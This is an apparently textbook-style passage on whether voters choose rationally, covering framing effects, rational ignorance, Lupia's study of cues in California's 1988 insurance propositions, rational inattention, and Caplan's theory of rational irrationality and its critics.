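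These attitudes to risk also appear outside student samples. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reports that researchers put prospect theory's original questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and got the same answers to nearly all of them. Ray (2024), in *Voters Will Take Risks To Avoid A Loss*, asked 1,012 US voters to choose between a sure $50 and a coin toss for $100, and about three quarters took the sure money. When the choice was between paying $50 and tossing a coin to pay either $100 or nothing, about three quarters gambled. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

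But voters may not treat candidates as they treat coin tosses. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, described parties to survey respondents as standing either at one point on a political scale or somewhere within a range of three points. Respondents did not systematically prefer the party with the precise position, but they were put off by descriptions that left them unable to judge where a party might stand. An unfamiliar challenger may therefore lose votes because voters know little about him, whether or not they are loss-averse.

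### Does the effect survive outside the classroom?

Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, put the question about J and K, unchanged, to 127 students and professionals. Programme K got 53% support when the question mentioned unemployment and 44% when it mentioned employment. They concluded that the 1988 result had not replicated, because neither figure differed significantly from an even split. But the effect of rewording is the difference between the two versions, which was 9 points in the same direction as in 1988. With only 40 people reading one version and 87 the other, the margin of error on that difference was about 19 points either way, so the result is compatible with both the original 18-point effect and no effect.

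The disease question did replicate in the same survey, with 62% choosing the sure programme in one version and 30% in the other. So did a question about a financial bailout of an EU country, in which the share choosing the sure option fell from 75% to 35% when the wording changed from money repaid to money lost. The drop was larger, from 77% to 25%, among people with at least five years of university study and some work experience.

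These questions ask people to choose between invented options. Sahn and colleagues tested descriptions of real problems on 3,510 US adults in January 2020. Half of their participants read about a problem worded positively or negatively, for instance that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital for adequate emergency care, or that 20% live too far away. On a seven-point scale, the negative wording raised anger by 0.67 points, the view that the problem was serious by 0.48, and the priority people thought the government should give it by 0.28.

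The other half also read about a policy costing $10 billion a year. In one version it would raise the share of people living close enough to a hospital from 80% to 90%, and in the other it would cut the share living too far away from 20% to 10%. Support for the two versions was almost identical, although halving a problem should be more attractive than raising a success rate by an eighth if people respond to ratios. The same was true of policies on school completion, drinking water and marine pollution. People rated one policy at a time and did not have to trade it against inflation, which may have made the ratios less important. Still, the result suggests wording changes how people feel about a problem more easily than it changes what they want done.

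Evidence from actual ballots is rare. Swiss citizens once voted at the same time on two nearly identical initiatives to lower the retirement age. Bütler and Maréchal (2007), in *Framing Effects in Political Decision Making*, found that the approval rates differed by nearly seven percentage points, although parties and interest groups made the same recommendations on both. They attributed the gap largely to what the titles emphasised. A gap that size would decide many referendums, but it is far smaller than the 50-point gap in the original disease experiment.

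In most campaigns, voters hear both sides' wording. Druckman (2001) traces pessimism about framing to the assumptions that citizens base their preferences on arbitrary information and that elites often use frames to manipulate them. In a 2004 experiment, Druckman showed some participants the opposite wording as well, and had others discuss the problem with people who had read it. Framing effects shrank greatly or disappeared. Competition between parties may therefore protect voters from much of the effect, though less so when one side can afford most of the advertising or when most people see only the ballot's wording.

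### When the wording is evidence

Some psychologists deny that people who respond to a frame are making a mistake. In 2006 Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that a speaker's choice of words *leaks* information. Sports commentators, for example, tend to talk about a team's wins when it is doing well and its losses when it is doing badly. A listener who hears about losses can reasonably infer that the team is doing worse than usual.

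Suppose Ruth reads in a newspaper that 20% of residents live too far from a hospital. Before reading it, she thought access was equally likely to be improving or getting worse. If she believes reporters choose the negative wording 70% of the time when access is getting worse and 30% of the time when it is improving, Bayesian updating on the wording alone raises her probability that it is getting worse from 0.5 to 0.7.

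Sahn and colleagues object that this still violates invariance, because the negative wording implies that things are worse than usual and the positive wording implies that they are better, which cannot both be true. This is a good objection when one person has seen both wordings, but it is less convincing when two people have each seen one, since people with different evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions. Where wording really is evidence, responding to it is rational even by the economists' definition.

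This defence does not explain the 1988 reversal well. The question stated exactly what each programme would do and described both in the same terms, so the wording gave no hint about which was better. At most, a student unsure how much unemployment matters might have taken the word as a sign that the questioner considered it important. Voters should not infer much from a candidate's wording either, because candidates choose words to win votes.

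### Preferences made while answering

Another explanation is that many people have no settled preference between J and K. Few voters have decided how much inflation they would accept to reduce unemployment by five points. When a pollster asks, they put together an answer from whatever comes to mind. The word "unemployment" may remind them of a neighbour who lost her job, while "employment" may not.

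If so, these people's preferences are incomplete, so they fail the economists' definition at an earlier step than it seemed. Incomplete preferences explain why a change of wording can change someone's choice, but they don't justify the change. This is also a problem for democracy. In Brookings' *Is popular rule possible?*, the political scientist Larry Bartels argues that if arbitrary changes in a question can produce contradictory answers, nobody can tell what the public wants. A government that consulted the 1988 students would have found a clear majority for K in one group and a slight majority for J in the other.

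In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman argued from such results that departures from the theory of rational choice are too systematic to be random error and too fundamental for theorists to accommodate by relaxing its rules. They concluded that one theory cannot describe both how people ought to choose and how they actually choose.

### What it costs to notice

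A resource-rational voter might not compare wordings. Turning 90% employment into 10% unemployment takes one subtraction, but she has to notice that it would matter, and she cannot restate every figure she reads. Thinking in ratios is also often useful. *A Ratio-Difference Theory of Choice* (Mahmoudi, Pingle and Wuthisatian, 2022) proposes that people compare quantities by both ratios and differences, so they may sometimes use one where the other is appropriate. A voter judging whether crime is rising quickly needs the ratio between two years' figures, but a voter weighing jobs against inflation needs to know how many people gain and lose, which is the same five points in either version.

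The students had little reason to work this out, since nothing depended on their answers. A voter has little more reason, because her ballot almost never decides the result. This can justify her habit of accepting a question as worded, as long as the habit serves her well elsewhere, but it does not justify the choices that result. Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, who found framing effects even among people who agreed, on reflection, that they should treat the two versions the same. Those people made a mistake by their own standard, whether or not avoiding it would have been worth the effort.

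## Voting with little knowledge on California's 1988 insurance measures

The students who chose between programmes J and K had two figures to compare for each, whereas Californians who voted in November 1988 faced 29 state measures, including five rival plans for reforming insurance. The text of those five ran to more than 26,000 words, according to *Democratizing Direct Democracy* (Kang, 2003).

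Suppose Ruth had been one of those voters, with an insurance bill of $800 a year. One measure, Proposition 103, promised to cut rates by 20%, which would save her $800 over five years. Suppose she has a 60% chance of voting in her own interest if she reads nothing, and a 90% chance if she reads everything. With 10 million voters and a close race, the chance that one ballot decides the result is about 1 in a million. Reading is then worth

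0.3 × $800 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.00024

Reading the five texts at 250 words a minute would take Ruth an hour and three quarters. If she values an hour at $10, that costs her about $17, which is about 70,000 times what she can expect to gain. Downs concluded in 1957 that most citizens do not learn about politics because learning costs more than the expected benefit. Economists call this *rational ignorance*.

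The argument is weaker for a public-spirited voter. If the right result is worth $100 to each of 28 million Californians, and Ruth values a stranger's dollar at ten cents, reading is worth $84 to her and she should do it. So citizens who vote for other people's sake have a good reason to study the measures first, unlike those who vote out of habit or to avoid a neighbour's disapproval.

### Five measures and $82 million

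According to Consumer Watchdog, insurers had blocked reform in the state legislature. The group's president, Harvey Rosenfield, led the coalition that drafted Proposition 103. The coalition went directly to the voters, so insurers and trial lawyers put forward measures of their own. The table lists the sponsors and main provisions of the measures and the results of a poll taken about two weeks before the election.

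| Measure | Sponsor | Main provisions | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | Discounts for good drivers | 36% | 47% |
| 101 | A state legislator and an insurance executive | Limits on lawyers' fees | 11% | 70% |
| 103 | Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate | Lower rates, discounts for good drivers, a ban on setting prices by neighbourhood | 50% | 34% |
| 104 | Insurance industry | "No-fault" insurance, in which each driver's own insurer pays; limits on lawyers' fees | 28% | 55% |
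| 106 | Insurance industry | Limits on lawyers' fees | 37% | 45% |

The Los Angeles Times' *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored* reported a poll of 1,376 likely voters. Roughly four in ten had not heard enough about Propositions 100, 103 and 106 to have any impression of them. But most people knew who Nader was, and 70% had a favourable opinion of him. Asked whether they trusted lawyers or insurers more, voters most often answered "neither".

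The two industries spent $82 million on the campaign, more than $65 million of it from insurers. Much of the insurers' money went to organisations that appeared to represent consumers. Only Proposition 103 passed.

### Lupia's exit poll

The political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, asked whether voters needed to know what was in the measures. He surveyed Los Angeles-area voters as they left the polls. Four questions tested their knowledge of the contents, such as which of the five measures would introduce no-fault insurance. He also asked how they had voted and where the insurance industry stood on each measure. The industry's position is an example of a *cue*, a piece of information that a voter can use in place of the details.

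Lupia classed voters as best informed if they did well on the test and knew the industry's position. The middle columns of the table show by how many percentage points the votes of two other groups differed from theirs.

| Measure | Low score, knew industry's position | Low score, did not know it | Rescored: knew it | Rescored: did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
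| 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

People who knew almost nothing about the contents of Proposition 103, but knew the insurers' position on it, voted almost exactly like the best informed. The votes of people who knew neither the contents nor the insurers' position differed from those of the best informed by 49 percentage points.

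The last two columns correct for a flaw in the test. Respondents ticked the measures that fitted each description, and Lupia gave a point for every measure they rightly left blank, so skipping a question could earn points but admitting not knowing earned none. About half of people ticking boxes at random would have counted as well informed. If right ticks earn a point, wrong ticks lose one and blanks count for nothing, the gap for people who knew the cue grows to between 3 and 8 points, still much smaller than the gap for those who did not.

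A more serious problem is that voters who scored well on the test but did not know the industry's position voted differently from the best informed. On the original scoring, the gap was 20 points on Proposition 100 and 26 on Proposition 106. If knowing a measure's contents were enough to find the right vote, learning who supported it should have changed little. Either the test missed the facts that mattered, or the insurers' position influenced votes regardless of the facts.

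The survey also could not show that the cue caused the similarity, because people who had noticed where the insurers stood may have differed from other voters in their political interest or opinions. Similar votes are also not necessarily good ones. Binder, Boudreau and Kousser (2011) note in *Shortcuts to Deliberation* that Lupia assumed voters, as buyers of insurance, would see the industry's interests as opposed to their own. That is plausible for most drivers, but Republicans in the newspaper's poll trusted insurers more than lawyers, and some may have taken the industry's support as a recommendation.

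### When an endorsement is worth following

Lupia later worked out with Mathew McCubbins when a person should believe a speaker. In their model, described in *The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004), a voter must choose between two options, and a speaker tells her that one of them is better or worse for her. The speaker may be lying or may not know the answer. If nothing outside the conversation keeps him honest, she should believe him only if she thinks it more likely than not that he wants the same result as she does, and there is some chance that he knows which option is better.

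Suppose Ruth thinks a measure is equally likely to help or hurt her, and a consumer group endorses it. Let *k* be the probability that the group knows the answer and *c* the probability that it shares her interests. Assume that a knowledgeable group tells the truth if it shares her interests and lies if it does not, and that an ignorant group endorses half of all measures at random. By Bayesian updating, the probability that the measure will help her is now

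kc + (1 − k)/2

With k = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the endorsement raises her probability from 0.5 to 0.74. If c is 0.5 or k is 0, the endorsement leaves it at 0.5.

A driver who regards the insurers as opponents should ignore their claims unless something discourages them from misleading her. In the model, a penalty for lying, a chance that someone checks the claim, or a cost of speaking can each make a speaker informative. In 1988 the insurers spent $65 million. Companies do not spend that much on a question that makes no difference to them, so a voter who knew which side they had paid for could learn something from the money even if she disbelieved every advertisement. The insurers therefore had good reason to use organisations with friendlier names.

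Lupia and McCubbins tested the model with coin tosses. One participant earned a dollar for each correct prediction, and an adviser told her "heads" or "tails". The adviser earned money either when she was right or when she was wrong. Hidden die rolls decided which, and whether he knew the answer. In some rounds, the researchers fined him for lying or might replace a false statement with the true one. The results broadly matched the model's prediction that people take advice when they have reason to.

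In a telephone survey of 1,464 people, the two researchers asked whether spending money on more prisons was a good idea. They told most respondents that the talk-show host Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue supported or opposed it. A host had the most influence on people who thought he knew about the subject and who usually agreed with him. Lupia concluded that shared ideology matters because people infer from it that a speaker agrees with them and is knowledgeable.

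Both experiments measured whether voters follow a cue and whether following it helps them, which are easy to confuse. A voter follows a cue if she believes that the speaker is knowledgeable and on her side, but following it helps her only if she is right about this. Lupia's doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), had already shown that rational voters who lack certain information can vote for the alternative that leads to the result they like least. A driver who took a front organisation's advice in 1988 could have had coherent beliefs and still have voted in a way that protected her insurer's profits.

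### Low-information rationality

The political scientist Samuel Popkin called a wider version of this defence *low-information rationality*. He argued that voters pick up most of the information they use without extra effort, while shopping, working or watching television, and draw sensible conclusions from it. A party label is the most useful piece of such information in elections for office. Kang compares it to a brand name, which saves a shopper from researching every product.

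Ballot measures carry no party label, and politicians often stay out of the campaign. Kang cites research that found at least one prominent politician took a public position on only 40% of measures. A politician who does take a position can have a large effect. In 1991, two thirds of voters in Washington State supported a proposal to limit the terms of elected officials. Then Tom Foley, the state's best-known congressman, pointed out that it would soon force him out of office. The proposal lost, and Foley's strongest supporters were three times as likely to vote against it as the people who disliked him most. A year later Foley stayed out of the campaign, and the proposal passed easily. Voters may have learned from Foley what the measure would do, or they may have voted on whether they liked him.

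Without a cue, people can vote against their own intentions. In 1980, Californians voted on a measure that would have weakened rent control, so a "yes" was a vote against rent control. In an exit poll, 23% of voters said they wanted to protect rent control but had voted "yes", and 54% opposed rent control but had voted "no". More than three quarters had voted for the opposite of what they wanted, despite an intense campaign.

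Popkin's best-known example of a cue that takes little effort to use comes from the 1976 presidential campaign, when Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without removing its husk. Popkin thought this gave Mexican American voters an easy test of whether Ford understood people like them. Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter*, objects that nobody has shown the test to be reliable. Showing that would require knowing whether Ford was less sensitive to their concerns than Ronald Reagan, his opponent in the primaries, and Bartels says neither he nor Popkin knows. In Gigerenzer's terms, Popkin showed that the rule was simple but not that it was ecologically rational.

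### Checking votes against what voters want

Richard Lau and David Redlawsk call a vote *correct* if it is the one the voter would have cast with full information, given her own values. Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, cite their own estimate that about 75% of voters in recent US presidential elections voted correctly. Tossing a coin between two candidates would give 50%, so 75% is about halfway between guessing and all votes being correct.

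In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins applied a similar test to California's 2008 Proposition 7, which would have required electricity companies to produce half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Students interviewed 1,002 voters leaving polling stations in San Diego. They first asked whether voters favoured a large increase in renewable energy even if electricity cost more. Later they asked how people had voted, tested their knowledge of two facts about the measure and asked where the energy companies stood.

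About 26% of voters voted against their stated preference. Supporters of renewable energy did this far more often than opponents (36% versus 12.5%), which suggests that many people vote "no" when unsure. Knowing the facts or the companies' position did not make people more likely to vote in line with their preference. Burnett and colleagues point out that Lupia assumed, without testing it, that informed voters choose what suits them.

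Their own test had little statistical power. Only 2.4% of respondents could answer all three knowledge questions, so the estimates for the best informed were very uncertain. A "no" vote was also not necessarily a mistake, because someone who wants more renewable energy may sensibly reject a particular plan for getting it.

Binder and colleagues report more encouraging results from four California measures on tribal casinos, also in 2008. Voters who knew that Governor Schwarzenegger supported the measures, and who felt he represented people like them, were 10 percentage points more likely to vote in line with their views on the issue. The difference was 14 points among the least informed voters. Research on Swiss referendums likewise found that poorly informed citizens who knew the parties' recommendations voted more like well-informed citizens.

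Bartels studied whole electorates using surveys from the six US presidential elections between 1972 and 1992, in which interviewers had rated how well informed each respondent was. He used the votes of well-informed people of the same age, income, religion and so on to estimate how each respondent would have voted if fully informed. For example, if 60% of poorly informed nurses in the Midwest voted Democratic, compared with 48% of the best-informed nurses there, the simulation would lower each poorly informed nurse's probability of voting Democratic from 0.60 to 0.48.

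The average gap over all voters was about 10 points. Only some of the errors cancelled out, because they tended to lean the same way. Presidents seeking re-election, or their parties' candidates, did almost five points better than they would have in a fully informed electorate, and Democrats did almost two points better. Five points is more than the margin in many presidential elections. If cues worked the way Popkin says, both advantages should have been close to zero.

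The simulation assumes that an uninformed nurse would vote like an informed one if she knew more. But people who follow politics may differ from those who don't in ways the surveys missed, such as how much they care about foreign affairs, so some of the 10-point gap may reflect different values. Those differences would have to be large to explain the whole gap.

### Who gains from shortcuts

Lau and Redlawsk also watched people use shortcuts. Participants in a mock presidential campaign chose which items of information to open on a computer screen, and the researchers recorded what they looked at. They tracked five heuristics, each of which can mislead:

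| Voter relies on | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The candidate's party | The candidate disagrees with the party on an issue that matters to the voter |
| The candidate's ideology | The voter takes a moderate for a liberal |
| Endorsements | The group had a different reason for its endorsement than the voter supposes |
| Polls | The voter settles for an acceptable front-runner and never finds a better candidate |
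| Appearance | A memorable picture, such as Michael Dukakis riding in a tank, outweighs everything else |

Almost everyone used some of these shortcuts, especially when the choice was complicated. Using them generally made people who knew a lot about politics more likely to vote correctly, but made people who knew little less likely to do so. This counts against the defence of ignorant voters, which assumed that shortcuts would help them most.

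The casino measures suggest the opposite, perhaps because the cue came from a politician whose position bore directly on a yes-or-no question. A candidate's face or poll numbers are a much weaker guide to policy. Bower-Bir and D’Amico (2013), in *A Tool for All People, but Not All Occasions*, attribute the result to poor measurement of heuristic use. Participants also chose their own shortcuts, so the novices who relied on them may have been those who found the choice hardest or cared least, and who would have voted badly anyway.

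### Choosing what to notice, or following a rule

Economists have their own model of the poorly informed voter, which they call *rational inattention*. Christopher Sims introduced the idea in 2003. Information may be freely available, but attending to it is costly, so people decide how much to notice and about what. In the simplest case there are two equally likely possibilities, and the chance of choosing correctly is

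1 / (1 + e<sup>−S/a</sup>)

S is what the person gains by being right, and *a* is the effort of attention per unit of information. She is right 73% of the time if S equals *a*, 88% if S is twice *a*, and about 52% if S is a tenth of *a*, which is hardly better than guessing.

In Filip Matějka and Guido Tabellini's model of elections, voters give more attention where they have more at stake, where information is easier to get and where they are more uncertain, and candidates adjust their policies to suit attentive voters. People with extreme preferences follow closely, so they gain influence. Parks and clean air, which benefit everyone a little, get too little money because few voters notice what candidates offer on these issues.

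The formula also has Downs's problem. Ruth's selfish stake in her insurance vote, $800 times one in a million, is so small that she should pay no attention and toss a coin. In the model, voters pay attention only if being right matters to them for some other reason, such as pride in voting well or concern for others. That added motive is another auxiliary assumption of the kind Simon described.

Theories of heuristics and of rational inattention both predict that Ruth will skip the 26,000 words and look for Nader's name. But as the stakes rise, a rationally inattentive voter becomes steadily more accurate, while a voter with a habit may not improve at all, because she keeps applying it until something makes her switch. The participants who kept ranking candidates badly under instant-runoff voting behaved more like the voter with a habit, even though they were playing for money and saw every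 result.

The models differ more sharply on bad cues. If Ruth knows how often a source misleads people like her, hearing from it cannot make her vote worse on average, because she can always ignore it. Following a rule such as "follow the group with the friendly name" can. If shortcuts reduce novices' chances of voting correctly, those novices are following rules that do not suit the situation, or they are wrong about how reliable their sources are. In the second case, their beliefs may still be coherent, but they lack the rational expectations that models like Matějka and Tabellini's usually assume.

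An experiment could test this by randomly assigning the cue, its reliability and the reward for a correct vote. The coin-toss study did part of such an experiment, and people mostly discounted advisers who profited from their mistakes. But those participants knew the adviser's incentives, or at least the odds of each, whereas the insurers tried to hide theirs from voters in 1988. Kang wants governments to publicise who is paying for each side of a ballot measure, prominently enough that inattentive voters notice. If voters are rationally inattentive, this should improve their votes by making a useful fact easier to learn. If they follow simple rules, the effect will depend on whether their rule responds correctly to the name they see.

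## Mistaken beliefs about the economy

A voter who knows little about a ballot measure can copy someone who knows more. A large electorate may also choose well without such help, because random mistakes cancel out.

Defenders of democracy cite the *miracle of aggregation* when critics complain that most voters know too little. A small informed minority can usually decide an election if everyone else votes at random. Suppose a million people vote, and 990,000 of them choose between Hale and Moreno by tossing a coin. The other 10,000 know which candidate suits them, and 6,000 of these choose Moreno, giving Moreno a lead of 2,000 votes. The coin tosses typically shift the margin by only about 1,000 votes, so Moreno wins about 98% of the time. With 100 million voters in the same proportions, the lead from informed voters would be 20 times the typical shift, and they would practically always decide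 the result.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) accepts that random mistakes would cancel out, but doubts that voters' mistakes are random. If 51% of the uninformed voters choose Hale, he leads among them by 19,800 votes, and Moreno loses even with all 10,000 informed votes. Bartels's simulation of fully informed electorates had already suggested that errors cancel only in part. Caplan looked for errors that lean in one direction in people's beliefs about the economy, because most policy disputes depend on economics.

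### The 1996 survey

His main evidence is the *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (1996), which the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University conducted jointly. In July and early August 1996, interviewers telephoned 1,511 randomly chosen adults and 250 economists and asked both groups many of the same questions. The economists all had doctorates, worked full time in the field and counted domestic economic policy among their specialities. The margin of error was 3 percentage points for the public and 7 for the economists.

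Caplan sorts most of the public's errors into four biases. The table gives an answer from the survey that illustrates each one.

| Bias | What people get wrong, according to Caplan | Answer in the survey | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimarket | They underestimate how competition makes the pursuit of profit useful to others | Oil companies' pursuit of profit, rather than supply and demand, explains the recent rise in petrol prices | 73% | 8% |
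| Antiforeign | They underestimate the gains from dealing with foreigners | Excessive spending on foreign aid is a major reason the economy is not doing better | 66% | 1% |
| Make-work | They judge prosperity by the number of jobs instead of the amount produced | Technology that displaces workers is a major reason the economy is not doing better | 46% | 2% |
| Pessimistic | They think conditions are worse than they are, and getting worse | The average American's standard of living will fall over the next five years | 29% | 8% |

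The two groups agreed on some issues. For example, 64% of the public and 67% of the economists considered inadequate education and job training a major problem. The economists were also sometimes to the left of the public. While 61% of the public blamed high taxes for holding the economy back, only 18% of the economists did.

Some of the public's beliefs about the economy can be shown to be wrong without relying on economists' judgment. The public's average guess at the unemployment rate was 20.6%, when the true rate was between 5% and 6%. Seventy percent thought the federal budget deficit had grown over the previous five years, although it had shrunk. Caplan also cites a survey from the mid-1990s that asked people to pick the two largest of six areas of federal spending. Foreign aid was the most common choice, at 41%, although it was the smallest area, with 1.2% of the budget. Only 14% picked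 Social Security, the public pension system, which was the largest with 21.6%.

On questions with less clear-cut answers, the economists might be the biased ones. They are well paid, their jobs are secure, and many people think they lean to the right. To check for this bias, Caplan used the survey to estimate how answers to each of 37 questions varied with education, economic training, income, job security, age, race, sex, party and ideology. He then calculated how a person with average income, politics and so on would answer if she also had a doctorate in economics. He calls such people the *enlightened public*.

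Caplan scored answers about why the economy was not doing better as 0 for "not a reason", 1 for "minor reason" and 2 for "major reason". On foreign aid, the public averaged 1.53 and economists 0.14. The "enlightened public", his estimate of what people would believe if they had economists' training but kept their own circumstances and ideology, averaged 0.28. Income, job security and politics therefore explain only about a tenth of the gap between the public and economists. Across the whole survey, Caplan attributes at most 20% of the disagreement to economists' circumstances and ideology, and the rest to what they know.

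### Biased beliefs can be coherent

Caplan calls these errors irrational because he judges beliefs by rational expectations, a standard under which people's mistakes should not all go in the same direction. His example is a commuter who underestimates the traffic every morning and so can't keep blaming a lack of information.

Beliefs that fail this test can still be coherent. If Omar hears about foreign aid only when a scandal makes the news, he may revise his beliefs correctly after every story and still end up certain that aid takes a quarter of the budget.

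Caplan considers two looser definitions of rationality. One covers anyone who revises beliefs by Bayesian updating, however wrong the beliefs are, and the other covers anyone who sincerely tries to find the truth. He replies that experiments have shown that people violate the first standard too, and that loosening the definition only preserves the word "rational". Most economic models of politics assume that voters' beliefs are unbiased, so the models fail if voters' errors tend in the same direction, even if we still call those voters rational.

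That is a good argument against the models, but it does not show that Omar reasons badly. Caplan grants that under the looser definitions a systematic error is only a symptom of irrationality. To show that voters are irrational, not just misinformed, he needs to explain why they make such errors.

### A demand curve for false beliefs

Many people are sure of their views on trade and resent anyone who tries to correct them. Ignorance alone doesn't explain this, since people who know nothing about a subject should have no firm opinion on it. Ignorant voters could disregard propaganda, just as a customer who knows nothing about used cars can disregard the salesman's promises. Caplan infers that people value some beliefs for their own sake, because the beliefs comfort or flatter them, as religious beliefs often do. He calls it *rational irrationality* when voters avoid the truth because they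 prefer what they already believe, as distinct from rational ignorance, in which they stop looking for the truth because the search is tiring.

Bryan Caplan treats false belief as a good that people consume. The quantity is how far a belief departs from the evidence, and the price is the money the believer expects to lose by acting on it. As with most goods, people consume more when the price falls.

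Suppose Carl enjoys thinking that his country's products are better than foreign ones. The first step of exaggeration is worth $50 to him. The next four are worth $40, $30, $20 and $10, and after that he doesn't want to exaggerate any more. He takes each step that is worth more to him than it costs.

| Situation | What each step of exaggeration costs Carl | Steps he takes |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on a tariff | 0.002 cents | 5 |
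| Buying a jacket | $25 | 3 |
| Buying a car | $600 | 0 |

When Carl votes, each step leads him to support a tariff that would cost him $200 more a year. But if he has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, the expected cost of each step is 0.002 cents a year, so he takes all five and votes for a tariff that would cost him $1,000 a year. If most voters have tastes like his, the tariff passes and everyone loses $1,000 a year. When he buys a car, each step would make him pay $600 too much, so he drops his prejudice and compares prices and repair records.

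Caplan argues that people like Carl believe whatever feels best until they notice that a mistake would hurt them, and then they think harder. He does not claim that they first work out the truth and then reject it. He reports that his own students often get angry when he tells them that excessive wages cause unemployment. But when they apply for jobs, they ask for modest salaries because they expect an employer to turn down a beginner who asks for too much.

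Another of his examples is Joseph Stalin, who supported the biologist Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics even though it damaged Soviet farming. Some Marxists objected to relativity and quantum mechanics on similar philosophical grounds. When Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet atomic project, asked its chief scientist about these objections, the scientist answered that there would be no bomb without the two theories. The authorities then cancelled a conference meant to start a purge of physics.

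Caplan admits that such examples do not prove his theory. The survey does not prove it either, because it shows only that people's beliefs are biased. According to his theory, the same person's confidence also changes with the consequences of being wrong. If Carl's confidence changed between the polling station and the car dealer's without any new evidence, he would be violating Bayesian updating. But shopping for a car also gives him new evidence, such as repair records, so his change of mind could be reasonable. To test the theory, researchers would have to increase the consequences of a mistake while keeping the evidence the same.

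### Are the economists right?

In 2008 the journal Critical Review published a set of responses to the book, along with Caplan (2008), *Reply to My Critics*. One critic, Donald Wittman, doubted that economists and the public were as far apart as Caplan claimed. Caplan replied that the gap is much larger than the one between the American far left and far right. This answers Wittman's doubt about the size of the gap, but a large gap does not show which group is mistaken.

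Roderick Kiewiet and Andrea Mattozzi defended the American public's support for free trade, and Caplan answered that they relied too heavily on one survey question. In 1996, the public looked fairly friendly to trade on one question and hostile on another. On the first, 55% said that trade agreements were good for the economy and 28% said they were bad. On the second, 54% said that the agreements had cost American jobs and only 17% said they had created any. These answers are compatible, since someone may think that cheaper goods are worth some lost jobs. Economists were themselves divided on jobs, with 50% saying that the agreements had created jobs and 42% saying that they had made little difference.

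*The very idea of rational irrationality* (Paulson, 2023) describes an objection by the political theorist Hélène Landemore that the studies behind Caplan's argument wrongly treat textbook facts, such as the number of senators from each state, as necessary for sensible voting. This objection counts more against studies that measure knowledge with a quiz than against the 1996 survey, which mostly asked about the economy.

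She also objects that the researchers framed their questions in ways that encouraged wrong answers. Interviewers did read people a long list of complaints and ask which were major reasons for the economy's troubles, so anyone inclined to agree with the interviewer would have seemed gloomy. But Caplan had noted in his book that the researchers chose the first 18 reasons because earlier polls often mentioned them, not because they expected disagreement. The economists heard the same list. Leading questions also cannot explain why people guessed that unemployment was above 20%, since nobody suggested a figure to them.

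Some of the public's pessimism may come from experience. *Bridging the Gap between the Public's and Economists' Views of the Economy* (Blendon 1997) reports that people's perceptions of their own finances gave a different picture of the economy from the official statistics. In the survey, 44% of the public said their family's income was falling behind the cost of living, compared with 8% of the economists. A person who judges the country by her own household and her neighbours' is relying on evidence, though from a small sample. Caplan found that the gap between the public and economists over the current state of the economy disappeared once he allowed for differences in job security and income growth. However, 70% of the public thought the average family was falling behind, many more than the 44% who said this of their own family.

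The political scientists Stephen Bennett and Jeffrey Friedman questioned whether economists should be the benchmark. They argued that a doctorate makes someone an expert in what economists have written, which may not be the truth about the economy, and that economists are as fallible as anyone else. Caplan replied that the first argument would discredit the natural sciences too, since scientists also learn most of what they know from reading. He agreed that human error is a reason to trust experts less, but denied that it is a reason to ignore their judgement.

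Caplan's reply is reasonable, but the economists have more authority on some questions than on others. Adjusting for income and politics cannot remove any mistake that economists learn from one another during their training. Nearly all the economists thought foreign aid was not a major problem. By contrast, 42% thought the average worker's wages had fallen behind the cost of living over the previous 20 years, 38% thought wages had kept pace and 18% thought they had risen faster. The 71% of the public who thought wages had fallen behind agreed with the largest group of economists, so their answer is poor evidence of bias.

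### Can anyone choose to be wrong?

Bennett and Friedman also objected to the theory itself, starting with rational ignorance. They argued that a voter cannot judge whether information is worth the effort of getting it, because she cannot know its value until she has it. Caplan answered that a rough guess at the value is enough, since almost everyone deletes spam unread. His answer works better for people who suspect there is something to learn than for a voter who thinks it obvious that tariffs save jobs and has never heard that anyone disagrees. She has no reason to ask whether more reading would be worth her time.

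Bennett and Friedman thought that rational irrationality made matters worse, because nobody can hold an opinion while thinking it incorrect. In their view, voters who do not know that their beliefs are false are making a mistake, and nobody chooses to make a mistake. Caplan replied that there are many degrees between a deliberate choice and a pure accident. A drunk driver chooses to drink and drive without choosing to crash, and harsher penalties can make him take a taxi. Similarly, a voter who refuses to listen to criticism because it upsets her has been negligent, even though she has not chosen a false belief.

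The comparison with the driver explains how incentives could affect beliefs that nobody consciously chooses. But the driver knows that drinking is dangerous, and Caplan has to show that voters have some similar warning that their views may be wrong. He also conceded Bennett and Friedman's point that the most fanatical people are usually members of the elite. He wrote that his theory does not predict this, though it doesn't rule it out either.

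The philosopher Loren Lomasky, who co-developed the expressive account of voting, thought Caplan had failed to distinguish two kinds of rationality. *Instrumental rationality* means acting to get what one wants, and *epistemic rationality* means believing what the evidence supports. Careful thought about politics takes time, so an instrumentally rational person will not put it above everything else. Lomasky concluded that the voters Caplan describes are rationally ignorant people who enjoy expressing their views. Lomasky and Caplan agree that voters get satisfaction from mistaken opinions and lose almost nothing by acting on them at the polls, so much of the dispute is about which word to use. In these terms, Carl is instrumentally rational and epistemically irrational when he votes for the tariff.

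### The scientist and the window

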